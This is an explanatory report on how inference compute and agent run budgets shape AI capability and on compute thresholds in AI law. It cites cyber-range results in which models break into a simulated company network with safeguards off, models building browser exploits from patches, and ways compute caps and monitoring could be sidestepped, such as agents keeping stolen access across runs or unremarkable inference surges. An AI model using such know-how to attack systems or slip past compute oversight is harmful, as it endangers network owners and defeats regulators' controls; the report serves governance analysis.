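Long runs often stop improving because the agent has stopped working. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied recorded runs on two benchmarks, AutoLab and FrontierSWE. Agents on AutoLab had between 2 and 12 hours for each research-engineering task, but two-thirds of the runs ended because the agent quit, typically after about a third of its time. AutoLab runs that had already ended accounted for 28 percent of the flattening of the benchmark's average performance curve.

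The researchers used the recordings to work out what other policies would have scored. Starting a new run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the best result, would have added 4.4 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. A policy that returned the last attempt instead would have scored about 8 points less than a single run.

Stopping an agent that was still working after 10 percent of the budget and giving its remaining time to a fresh run lowered the score by more than 5 points on both benchmarks. On AutoLab, even an agent that had gone 30 percent of its budget without improving scored 6.2 points higher if it continued than if it was restarted.

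A long stall did make an improvement in the next stretch less likely, but it didn't make the improvement smaller when it came. The size depended on headroom, meaning how far the run's best score was below what other runs achieved on the same task. The decision then resembles the value-of-computation rule for a single step of thought. Continuing is worthwhile if

(chance of an improvement) × (its expected size) > cost of the extra time.

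A rule that stops runs when they stall can stop the run with the higher expected gain. For example, a stalled run with a 5 percent chance of gaining 20 points has an expected gain of 1 point, while a run that is still improving, with a 20 percent chance of gaining 2 points, has an expected gain of 0.4.

A restart also discards what the agent has learned. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points on 17 tasks with one continuous 12-hour run each, against 36.1 for the best of six two-hour runs. *SEAR* (2026), in which agents write programs to control robots, compared an hour-long session with three 20-minute ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 2.9 points higher in the long session, because it usually had its first success within 20 minutes. Four other models took longer to succeed and gained between 14.5 and 31.9 points. McFadyen and colleagues likewise found that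 short runs did best on questions an agent can finish quickly.

A long run's advantage may not last indefinitely. Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, ran agents for 24 hours on a programming contest with no known best solution. They compared the agents' progress with independent sampling, in which an entrant with k₁ attempts beats one with k₂ attempts with probability

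k₁ ÷ (k₁ + k₂).

A run with twice as many attempts as another should therefore win two-thirds of comparisons between them. By the end of the day, the agents were gaining less from extra time than this formula predicts, while the best human contestants kept improving for two weeks. This evidence comes from one contest and two agent systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. But Opus 4.8's improvement also slowed on the full EdgeBench suite, where its average score was 39.0 after two hours, 50.9 after ten and 51.3 after twelve.

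### Slow tools and expensive experiments

An agent that has to wait for its tools can't make full use of a large token budget. If each experiment takes five minutes and the agent runs them one at a time, it can do at most 12 in an hour, however fast the model is. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) shows this effect in text adventure games. When the game responded instantly, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter one in Detective, because it could take more turns in the same time. When each action took about 50 seconds, both models took a similar number of turns, and the larger one did better because it chose its actions more carefully.

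Experiments can also use up the money. METR has proposed a measure that counts them together with tokens and human labour. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget x at which

improvement from x dollars of agent work = improvement from x dollars of human work.

An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people become a better buy than the agent. This definition assumes that returns diminish faster for agents than for people. If agents are at least as good a buy as people at every budget, they have no expenditure horizon.

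METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated from interviews that each further 1 percent reduction takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. It then had six models try to improve a record from March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on a run over five days.

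GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and made training about 1.5 percent faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4 percent.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. If they account for 80 percent, making tokens free would lower the total by only a fifth. Yet METR doubts that cheaper experiments would lengthen the horizons much. They would let an agent reach the same result for less money, but probably wouldn't lead it to better ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of which adjusted the same few settings.

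METR compares such an agent to an apple picker who can reach only the low branches. The agent quickly picks what it can reach, and running it again doesn't extend its reach. One of the human contributors also thought the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for each 1 percent, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The newest models in the test were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the results don't show whether later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have better ideas.

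### Is the ceiling real?

A small gain at the end of a test doesn't mean that the curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the largest budget, B, as

slope = (score at B − score at B/2) ÷ log₁₀ 2,

and treat less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak growth. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. The small average gain there covered only a short stretch of the curve, and it amounts to about 9 points per tenfold increase, compared with about 0.1 on HealthBench.

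If the curve really is flat, an evaluator can next check how the runs ended. If many hit a turn cap or a timeout, the evaluator can raise that limit and see whether scores rise. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a call to the model exceeded 90 minutes. If agents stopped on their own, the evaluator can tell them to continue. On AutoLab, GPT-5.5 typically stopped after 21 percent of its allotted time. It ranked last of seven models in points gained per hour allowed, but second in points gained per hour worked.

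Lost context can also hold scores down. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a million-token context window than with a 200,000-token one. The gap was still 4.4 points after twelve hours. The model could save notes in files with either window. An evaluator who tested only the smaller window could have mistaken some of that gap for a limit of the model.

Scores may also stop improving because of problems with the scoring. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 got identical scores at all five effort levels on two programming tasks. The model had already earned every available point, and the remaining failures led the researchers to find two faults in the program that checked its work.

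Running other models under the same conditions can show whether the test itself is the limit. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while most of their successors kept improving with the same scaffold and budget. The two older models had therefore reached their own limits, at least with that scaffold. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one, so only Sonnet's curve suggests that the model had reached the limit of its ability.

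## Can inference compute replace training compute?

Developers can partly replace training compute with inference compute by letting an existing model work for longer instead of training a better one. A model trained with a tenth of a larger model's compute can often match it by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute, but on problems far beyond the smaller model's ability, its scores level off before they reach the larger model's. This tradeoff matters to regulators because whether a model is covered by several laws depends on how much compute was used to train it.

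### Board games and mathematics, 2021 to 2024

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and inference compute in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens to connect their own sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method and saved copies at many points during training. Each copy chose its moves with a tree search guided by the network. Jones fixed the search tree at 64 nodes during training, then varied it from 1 to 512 nodes afterwards.

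On a 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to a single node and could not be reduced further. Jones had expected that improving play through search would take much less compute than improving it through training, and was surprised that the two amounts were so close. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might arise.

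Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended the comparison to language models in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). They examined five techniques, including repeated sampling, chain of thought and pruning, which removes the least important weights from a trained network. Their estimates, made with models like GPT-4 in mind, depend on the task:

| Type of task | Training compute falls by a factor of | Inference compute rises by a factor of |
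|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10 | 10–100 |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | about 100 | 100–1,000 |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many cheap attempts | 1,000–10,000 | 100,000–1 million |

The first row leaves out tasks that depend on specific facts. The last row is the least certain because Villalobos and Atkinson saw such large exchanges only in programming and formal proofs, and had to extrapolate over twice the range of their data. On an easier mathematics benchmark, more samples eventually stopped helping.

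They also found that the exchange rate changes with the level of performance. When they repeated Jones's experiment, weak Hex players could make up for 10 times less training compute with about 40 times more search compute. The range of possible exchanges shrank near perfect play and disappeared at perfect play.

Companies with many users usually do the reverse and use more training compute to reduce inference compute. They train a smaller model on more text than would be efficient if only training compute mattered. By the same estimates, a developer can cut inference compute to a fifth this way by using about 16 times as much training compute.

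In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether inference compute could replace training compute when total compute was held equal. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra inference compute on high-school competition mathematics and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered straight away. The smaller model either revised its answers or searched among partial solutions using a second network to score each step.

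How much extra inference the smaller model can afford depends on how heavily people will use it. Let M be the ratio of the two models' sizes, and R the number of tokens the model will write in use divided by the number it read in training. If both models may use the same total compute, the smaller one can multiply its inference compute by

k = M + 3(M − 1) ÷ R.

The 3 is there because a token takes three times as much compute in training as in use. With M = 14, the three levels of use that Snell and colleagues considered give:

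| Tokens in use ÷ tokens in training (R) | Inference compute multiplied by (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

A model that people rarely use can therefore spend a lot of inference compute on each question before its total compute matches the larger model's. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty, based on how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 samples. With extra inference, the smaller model generally beat the larger one on easy and medium questions, and on some hard ones when R was low. The larger model did better on harder questions with heavy use. Extra inference barely helped on the hardest questions.

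Six months later, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on a similar set of problems. The best way to spend the compute depended on the model, the scoring network and the problem's difficulty. High-school mathematics is a favourable case because even a small model may know the necessary facts and mainly has to combine them correctly.

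### A factor of 14 or a factor of 25?

The models in these results are far weaker than current ones. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) gives the most recent estimate, based on public test results. It groups models by training compute and number of tokens used, then averages the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70 percent, while models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

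Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving a factor of 10 in training costs a factor of about 10^1.4, or 25, in inference. But the token counts give a smaller number:

1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4 ≈ 10^1.16.

If 10^1.4 were right, the better-trained models would have needed only about 64,000 tokens. The published counts therefore imply that inference is a better substitute for training than the headline figure suggests.

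The factor of 14 is close to Jones's 15, but Jones counted computation and Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens. A model with less training usually has fewer parameters, so it needs fewer operations per token. If it had 30 percent as many active parameters, 14.4 times the tokens would take only about 4.3 times the compute.

The estimate is also rough. Each group covers a threefold range of training compute, so two models from the groups compared here could differ by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 30. For most closed models, the training compute is itself an outside estimate. The analysis also compares different models, while the ideal test would run the same models at several budgets. Newer models tend to score higher and use more tokens, so some of the apparent effect of compute may come from better training methods.

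### Why equal-capability curves bend

The limits of the exchange are easiest to see on a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. An equal-capability curve joins all the combinations that produce the same score. The curves that Villalobos and Atkinson drew are closer to an L than to the straight, downward-sloping line that a constant exchange rate would produce. On the left, the curve is nearly vertical because a model with too little training can't reach the score with any amount of inference. On the right, it is nearly flat because further training barely reduces the inference that an already well-trained model needs.

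Inference compute and training compute can replace each other only within a middle range. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* says this range often spans a few orders of magnitude. Villalobos and Atkinson expected one or two orders of magnitude for a single technique, and two or three when developers combine techniques that work in different ways. Techniques that work in similar ways, such as two that both shrink the model, interfere with each other.

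Ruiloba Portilla found rough L-shapes in the 2026 data too, though the data included few or no models for many combinations of training and inference compute. On a test of reasoning about long documents, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ operations needed ten times as many tokens as those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ to get the same score.

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison. OpenAI released them on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. The gap in compute per token is smaller, since the models have 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model did better throughout, but how much the extra tokens helped varied greatly by task.

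On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. If those trends continued, the smaller model would need about 140,000 (10^5.15) times as many tokens to match the larger model's gain from a tenfold increase. On tau2-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests, the smaller model gained more.

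Each of these slopes depends on only two effort settings, so the exact ratios mean little. The overall pattern is more believable, since the larger model had its greatest advantage on the harder benchmarks, much as Snell and colleagues had found two years earlier. The slopes indicate that on harder and longer tasks the better-trained model gains more from each extra token, and the smaller one falls further behind. This contradicts Ruiloba Portilla's statement at one point that inference replaces training most effectively on those tasks.

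### When does the smaller model save compute?

Training happens once, while the extra inference recurs with every question, so the smaller model saves compute only up to a certain number of questions. We can estimate that number from the GPQA figures if we assume sizes for the models. Suppose the larger one has 100 billion active parameters and the smaller one 30 billion. This ratio fits the usual training recipe, in which a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times the parameters.

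| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Training (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 30 billion |
| Tokens to score 70% on the benchmark | 111,300 | 1.6 million |
| Operations to score 70% on the benchmark | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The last row multiplies the tokens by two operations per active parameter. The two models use the same total compute after

(10²⁵ − 10²⁴) ÷ (9.6 × 10¹⁶ − 2.2 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁸

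uses. It would be easy to take this for 120 million questions, but the token counts are totals for the whole benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if the models answered each one once, the break-even point is about 24 billion questions.

A service with 300 million users who each ask one question a day would reach the break-even point in 80 days. A laboratory, a government or a criminal group with a million questions would stay far below it, and using the smaller model would cut its total compute by about nine-tenths. Longer tasks lower the break-even point. If the larger model needs a million tokens for each task and the smaller one still needs 14.4 times as many, their total compute is equal after about 14 million tasks.

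The calculation assumes that every question is about as hard as those on the benchmark and that 70 percent is good enough. It omits the compute used for attention and for processing input text, and it counts an operation in training as equal to one in use. Comparing monetary costs could give a different result, but one that would soon be out of date because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* observes.

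Extra inference is thus most useful to someone with a few valuable problems. Ord (2025) concludes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that someone who steals a model to find out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon can use a great deal of inference on each task, because they need good performance on only a few. A company that wants to replace thousands of workers can't do the same, because if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once.

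### Training on the results of inference

Developers can also use inference compute to improve the next model. They let a model work on problems with a large compute budget, then train a new model to give the same answers with much less compute. Researchers call the first step amplification and the second distillation.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017, is the standard example. Toby Ord describes how it worked in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

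1. The network plays 25,000 games against itself, using a search that consults it thousands of times.
2. Training adjusts the network so that it predicts the moves the search preferred and the winner of each game.
3. The improved network guides the search in the next 25,000 games.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and played 29 million games in 40 days. By the end, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, roughly that of a human professional. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. With search, the program's rating was 5,185, so training had still left a gap of more than 2,000 points between playing with search and playing without it.

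A similar method could work for language models wherever software can check the answers. Suppose a model with 30 billion active parameters uses a million tokens on each of a million programming problems, which takes 6 × 10²² operations. The developer keeps one working solution of 10,000 tokens for each problem and trains the next model on these solutions, which adds only about 2 × 10²¹ operations. If the new model can then solve similar problems in 10,000 tokens each, it saves nearly all the inference compute, and after about a million more problems the savings equal the compute used to find the solutions and train on them.

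The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the model can find a solution to every problem and that the new model learns the skill completely. In 2024, Snell and colleagues left this kind of loop to future work. Reinforcement learning already does something similar. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on training the model to predict text.

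Ord is less sure that language models can repeat the whole cycle hundreds of times, as AlphaGo Zero did. The process might stall early, need a larger model at each round, or work only in fields like mathematics and programming. In October 2025, Ord wrote that no laboratory was yet known to have succeeded with this approach. The evidence in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis is indirect. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would minimise training compute, so producing training data with them takes less compute. But serving ordinary customers is also a good reason to build smaller models.

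### Laws that count training compute

Regulators adopted training compute as a yardstick because it had predicted capability fairly well. A threshold lets them draw a line around a handful of powerful models and leave the rest of the industry alone. The main examples are:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶, along with a revenue test | Transparency duties for developers |
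| US executive order under Biden, since rescinded | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| Proposal by MIRI | 10²² | Declaration, approval and oversight |
| Proposal by MIRI | 10²⁴ | Ban on training |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely. The agreement would also ban post-training (the later stage that includes reinforcement learning) that uses more than 10²³ operations. The programming example above would stay under that limit even if the rule counted all the inference used to produce the solutions.

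Ord's essay for Forethought argued in February 2025 that inference scaling threatened to break this whole approach. A developer could train a model below the threshold and then give it enough inference to match one above it. Ord suggested a rule of thumb, measured in orders of magnitude:

effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute.

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute then has an effective compute of nearly 10²⁷, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. That would take it from well below the European threshold to well above the Californian one.

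A factor of 0.7 means that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, more orders of magnitude of inference compute, which matches Ruiloba Portilla's headline figure. With the corrected 1.16, the same model would reach about 10^27.4, so the correction slightly strengthens Ord's argument. More importantly, the L-shaped curves suggest that such a rate usually doesn't hold across three orders of magnitude of training compute.

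DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, shows that a model trained with less compute than the European threshold can compete with the leading models. According to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*, R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a third of the threshold, and matched the results OpenAI had reported for o1. R1's long chains of thought only partly explain its performance, because it had also learned in training how to use them.

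Ruiloba Portilla replies to Ord that training still sets the limits. In the 2026 data, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Gains from extra tokens diminished in every half-year period, and scores eventually levelled off or fell. If this pattern holds generally, no amount of inference will bring a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP up to the level of one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP on all tasks, but regulators would still have to allow for smaller gains from inference when they choose a threshold.

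Ord's original essay already mentioned plateaus, and the October version concluded that inference scaling complicates thresholds without making them useless, since the most capable models will probably combine heavy training with heavy inference. Ord also expected developers to keep increasing the amount of inference models could use before plateauing. The data partly supports this, since the number of tokens at which models reached their best scores generally rose from one period to the next.

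The reply is weakest for some of the tasks that worry regulators most. Ruiloba Portilla studied ordinary benchmark runs and left out repeated sampling with a check on the results. Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated the largest exchange between training and inference compute for that method, and they named hacking as one field where it might apply, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked. In the AI Security Institute's tests, the best models kept solving more hacking exercises as their budgets rose to tens of millions of tokens. This also suggests that averages over science and mathematics questions understate what inference can add in hacking.

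### Leading models below 10²⁶

Thresholds can also miss models that advance the state of the art, for reasons that have little to do with inference. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that outsiders often overestimate the figure and that in many cases it was far lower, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

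Anthropic had earlier told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't count as a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quotes. The company then expected future models to be much bigger.

backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes reinforcement learning, so a developer can't have moved the missing compute into post-training. backslashN also worries about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a leading model needs less compute than expected, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous one.

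A reader replied that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10²⁶. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos. He based that guess on Anthropic's overall supply of chips, and Anthropic now says that such estimates tend to be too high. A legal threshold of 10²⁶ applied to each model separately would miss most of the Claude models of 2026. California's law uses its threshold to identify companies, so one very large model may be enough to bring a developer under the law. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and could still cover many models below 10²⁶.

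Inference may have helped these models reach the frontier, but more efficient training probably explains much of their progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who considers raw compute a poor measure for this reason. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text before reinforcement learning. Such limits would account for better training methods, but not for what a model gains from reinforcement learning or from long reasoning during use.

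### Should the rules count inference as well?

One remedy is a second, lower threshold. Ord suggests that a rule could cover every model above 10²⁶ operations, and any model above 10²⁴ whose developer trained it to benefit from large inference budgets. This would catch many reasoning models but make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear. Adding inference to the total is harder still, because thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, and the amount of inference depends on what each user does with a model after its release.

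Another option is to regulate models by what they can do with a large compute budget. The EU's law allows this, because its AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. The code of practice that accompanies the law also requires developers to account for inference compute. Ord notes that California's law doesn't allow a switch to capability thresholds.

Caparelli Piochi proposes three additions to the European code. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for each call to the model, test for dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's full reasoning in high-risk uses for auditors to read. None of this requires a scientific breakthrough. But an agent can make hundreds of calls for one task, so its total reasoning can far exceed the declared maximum per call. Users who run an open model on their own computers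 can also change its settings, and in those cases the proposal relies on information the developer publishes with the model. The proposal also would not cover a small model that has learned from a larger one's answers and needs no extra inference to use what it learned.

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Extra inference can therefore help open models catch up with closed ones, whose developers can at least refuse requests and cut off users. The paper argues that oversight should extend beyond the model to the companies that develop and deploy AI and the cloud providers that supply the compute.

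Goemans and colleagues also consider the objection that regulators should keep focusing on the strongest models, because the underlying model still determines what inference can achieve. They accept that model-level rules remain necessary, but respond that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if only a few have access to the most capable systems.

A cloud provider could verify its customers' identities, scan some of their work for signs of misuse, or look for unusual surges in inference. All three raise legal or technical problems, particularly over privacy, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that a surge would always stand out. Judging by the GPQA figures, it often wouldn't. The larger model in the break-even example used about 560 tokens per question. Ten thousand times as many is 5.6 million, which is less than evaluators already allow agents for a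 single software task.

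## Does a limit on one run limit the whole system?

A deployment may contain many runs, so a cap of 10 million tokens on each run doesn't determine how much computation the system will use in total. Whether the cap restricts what the system can achieve depends largely on whether a later run can continue the work of an earlier one.

### What sets the size of a budget

The size of a real budget depends on token prices, chip supply, how fast a model writes, how long its context is and how much the operator is willing to pay. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a million output tokens cost $4 from Kimi K2.6 and about $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The leading models wrote between 30 and 60 tokens a second for each user.

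Estimates of how fast prices fall differ widely because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, track the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score, and find that the cost falls by a factor of 13 a year. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at about 66 percent a quarter, and slows to about 32 percent a quarter two years later. In one example, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

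Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a broad index of benchmarks falls by a factor of 73 a year, taking the median over several score levels. The estimate is fragile. A weighted average gives a factor of 32,000, which drops to 27 if one score level is left out.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds much slower declines in 21,024 posted prices. The price of the same model fell by about 10 percent a year, and the price per token for a given quality fell by about half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower prices. Zhu's index seems to reflect the whole range of models on sale, while Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest one that is good enough. A buyer who keeps switching to whichever model that is should get something close to the faster decline.

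For such a buyer, a dollar cap gets looser every year even if nobody changes it. If costs fall by a factor of 13, $10 buys what cost $130 a year earlier.

The same chips can do much less work when contexts are long, because they have to read stored data about all the preceding text to generate each new token. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's newest chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. The estimate fell to 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to how agents work in long sessions.

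The world's capacity to run AI agents is growing quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on the best current models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Delays in building data centres could slow this growth.

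Some operators are willing to pay for a lot of compute. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values the researchers' usage at OpenAI's public prices. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### A hard task for $168

Single tasks can cost very little by comparison, even hard ones. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which is a simulated company network that a model has to break into. The network has strong security controls, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that its builders did not plant a way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs,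 from which the last row here follows:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |
| Cost per hour | about $11 | about $10 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Every completed Astra run succeeded, so there are no failed attempts to add to the cost of a success. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A real attack could cost more, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

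The median cost fell by 61 percent between two models that OpenAI released less than three months apart. This is close to the 66 percent a quarter that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores, but it comes from only one task.

Open models can also do difficult work cheaply. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from patches that hadn't yet reached users.

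### Money and time are different limits

At $10 or $11 an hour, one agent can't spend much money before a deadline. Suppose an operator has $10 million and tokens cost $10 per million. The money buys 10¹² tokens. If a single stream produces 100 tokens a second, writing them all takes

10¹² ÷ 100 = 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 317 years.

An operator who wants results sooner has to spend most of the money on streams that run at the same time:

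| Deadline | Most that one stream can write | Cost of that stream | Streams needed to spend $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.6 million tokens | $86 | 116,000 |
| 1 week | 60 million tokens | $605 | 16,500 |
| 30 days | 259 million tokens | $2,592 | 3,860 |
| 1 year | 3.2 billion tokens | $31,600 | 317 |

The limit is the speed of a single stream, not the total output of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can generate about 400,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 when the inputs are short. One rack could therefore produce the trillion tokens in 29 days, but only by running more than ten thousand streams at once, each at about 35 tokens a second. Spending more money would not make the rack generate a single stream thousands of times faster.

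How much the parallel streams help depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence. If a task takes W tokens in total, a fraction s of them have to come one after another, and n streams at v tokens a second share the rest equally, the task takes

T = (W ÷ v) × (s + (1 − s) ÷ n).

This is Amdahl's law, which computer designers use to calculate how much extra processors speed up a task. With 10,000 streams each generating 100 tokens a second, a trillion tokens take 12 days if s is zero, 23 days if 0.01 percent of the tokens have to be generated in sequence, and more than three years if 1 percent do.

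Searching 10,000 separate programs for security flaws can be divided almost perfectly among many agents, because what an agent finds in one program rarely matters for the next. So can checking the separate cases of a mathematical proof. Work divides badly when each step depends on the one before, as in a proof where every step uses the previous result, or an attack where the agent can reach each machine only from the last one it took over. Writing a large program is in between. One agent can decide how the parts will fit together, and many agents can then write them, but somebody has to combine the parts and find out why they don't work together.

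Spending more can save some time even on a task that can't be split up, because some runs happen to finish sooner than others. Twelve copies of GPT-6.2 Astra could attack Zero Energy at the same time and all stop as soon as one succeeded. If they took as long as the twelve runs in AISI's test, the operator would wait 5.3 hours instead of the median 15.4 and pay about $600 instead of $168. A thousand copies would presumably be only slightly faster, since even the fastest run has to go through all the steps.

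### What survives the end of a run

An agent near the end of its budget can write down what it has done and what remains. An agent in the next run reads the notes and continues the work. Compaction does something similar within a run, but notes in a file can last for months, and any number of agents can read them.

Handing over work has a cost. Suppose a task takes W tokens, each run may use at most B, and a new run needs c tokens to read the notes and get its bearings. The number of runs needed is about

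W ÷ (B − c).

With W = 50 million, B = 5 million and c = 500,000, the task takes 12 runs instead of 10. If catching up takes 4 million tokens, the task takes 50 runs and five times as many tokens in total as it would with no catching up. If catching up takes 5 million, the agents never make progress, and the cap on one run puts the task out of reach. Better notes make c smaller, so an agent that writes them can do more under the same cap.

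Notes can also leave out something important. If each hand-over has a 5 percent chance of losing a fact that the task depends on, and no later run can recover it, the chance that every hand-over succeeds is 57 percent in the 12-run version, which has 11 hand-overs, and only 8 percent in the 50-run version, which has 49. A low cap can therefore limit the whole system somewhat even when it doesn't stop work from passing between runs.

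But agents can often recover what the notes omit. A new run can read and test a half-written program that is still on the disk, so the environment acts as a memory even if the agent has no file for notes. In most tests, though, each run starts from a clean copy of the task, so the threshold of 30 million tokens for The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated attack, applies to a fresh start. On a real network, an agent that stopped after 10 million tokens might leave behind stolen passwords or access to several machines, and the next run could start from there unless someone had noticed and shut the agent out.

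Several agents can also work at the same time, each with its own context window. Often one agent divides up the work and reads reports from the others. Suppose each report is 2,000 tokens long and a coordinator can read 50 of them, which fills half of a 200,000-token window. One coordinator can then direct 50 agents, and each of those can direct 50 more, making a team of 2,551. If each agent may use a million tokens, the team can use about 2.6 billion.

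The weakness of such a team is that its members receive little information about each other's work. A worker that processes a million tokens passes on 2,000, or 0.2 percent. If two workers make conflicting assumptions, the conflict may not appear in their reports. Adding a level of coordinators multiplies the team's budget by about 50, but it also adds another round of waiting and another summary in which details can be lost. The team is useful mainly for work that divides well.

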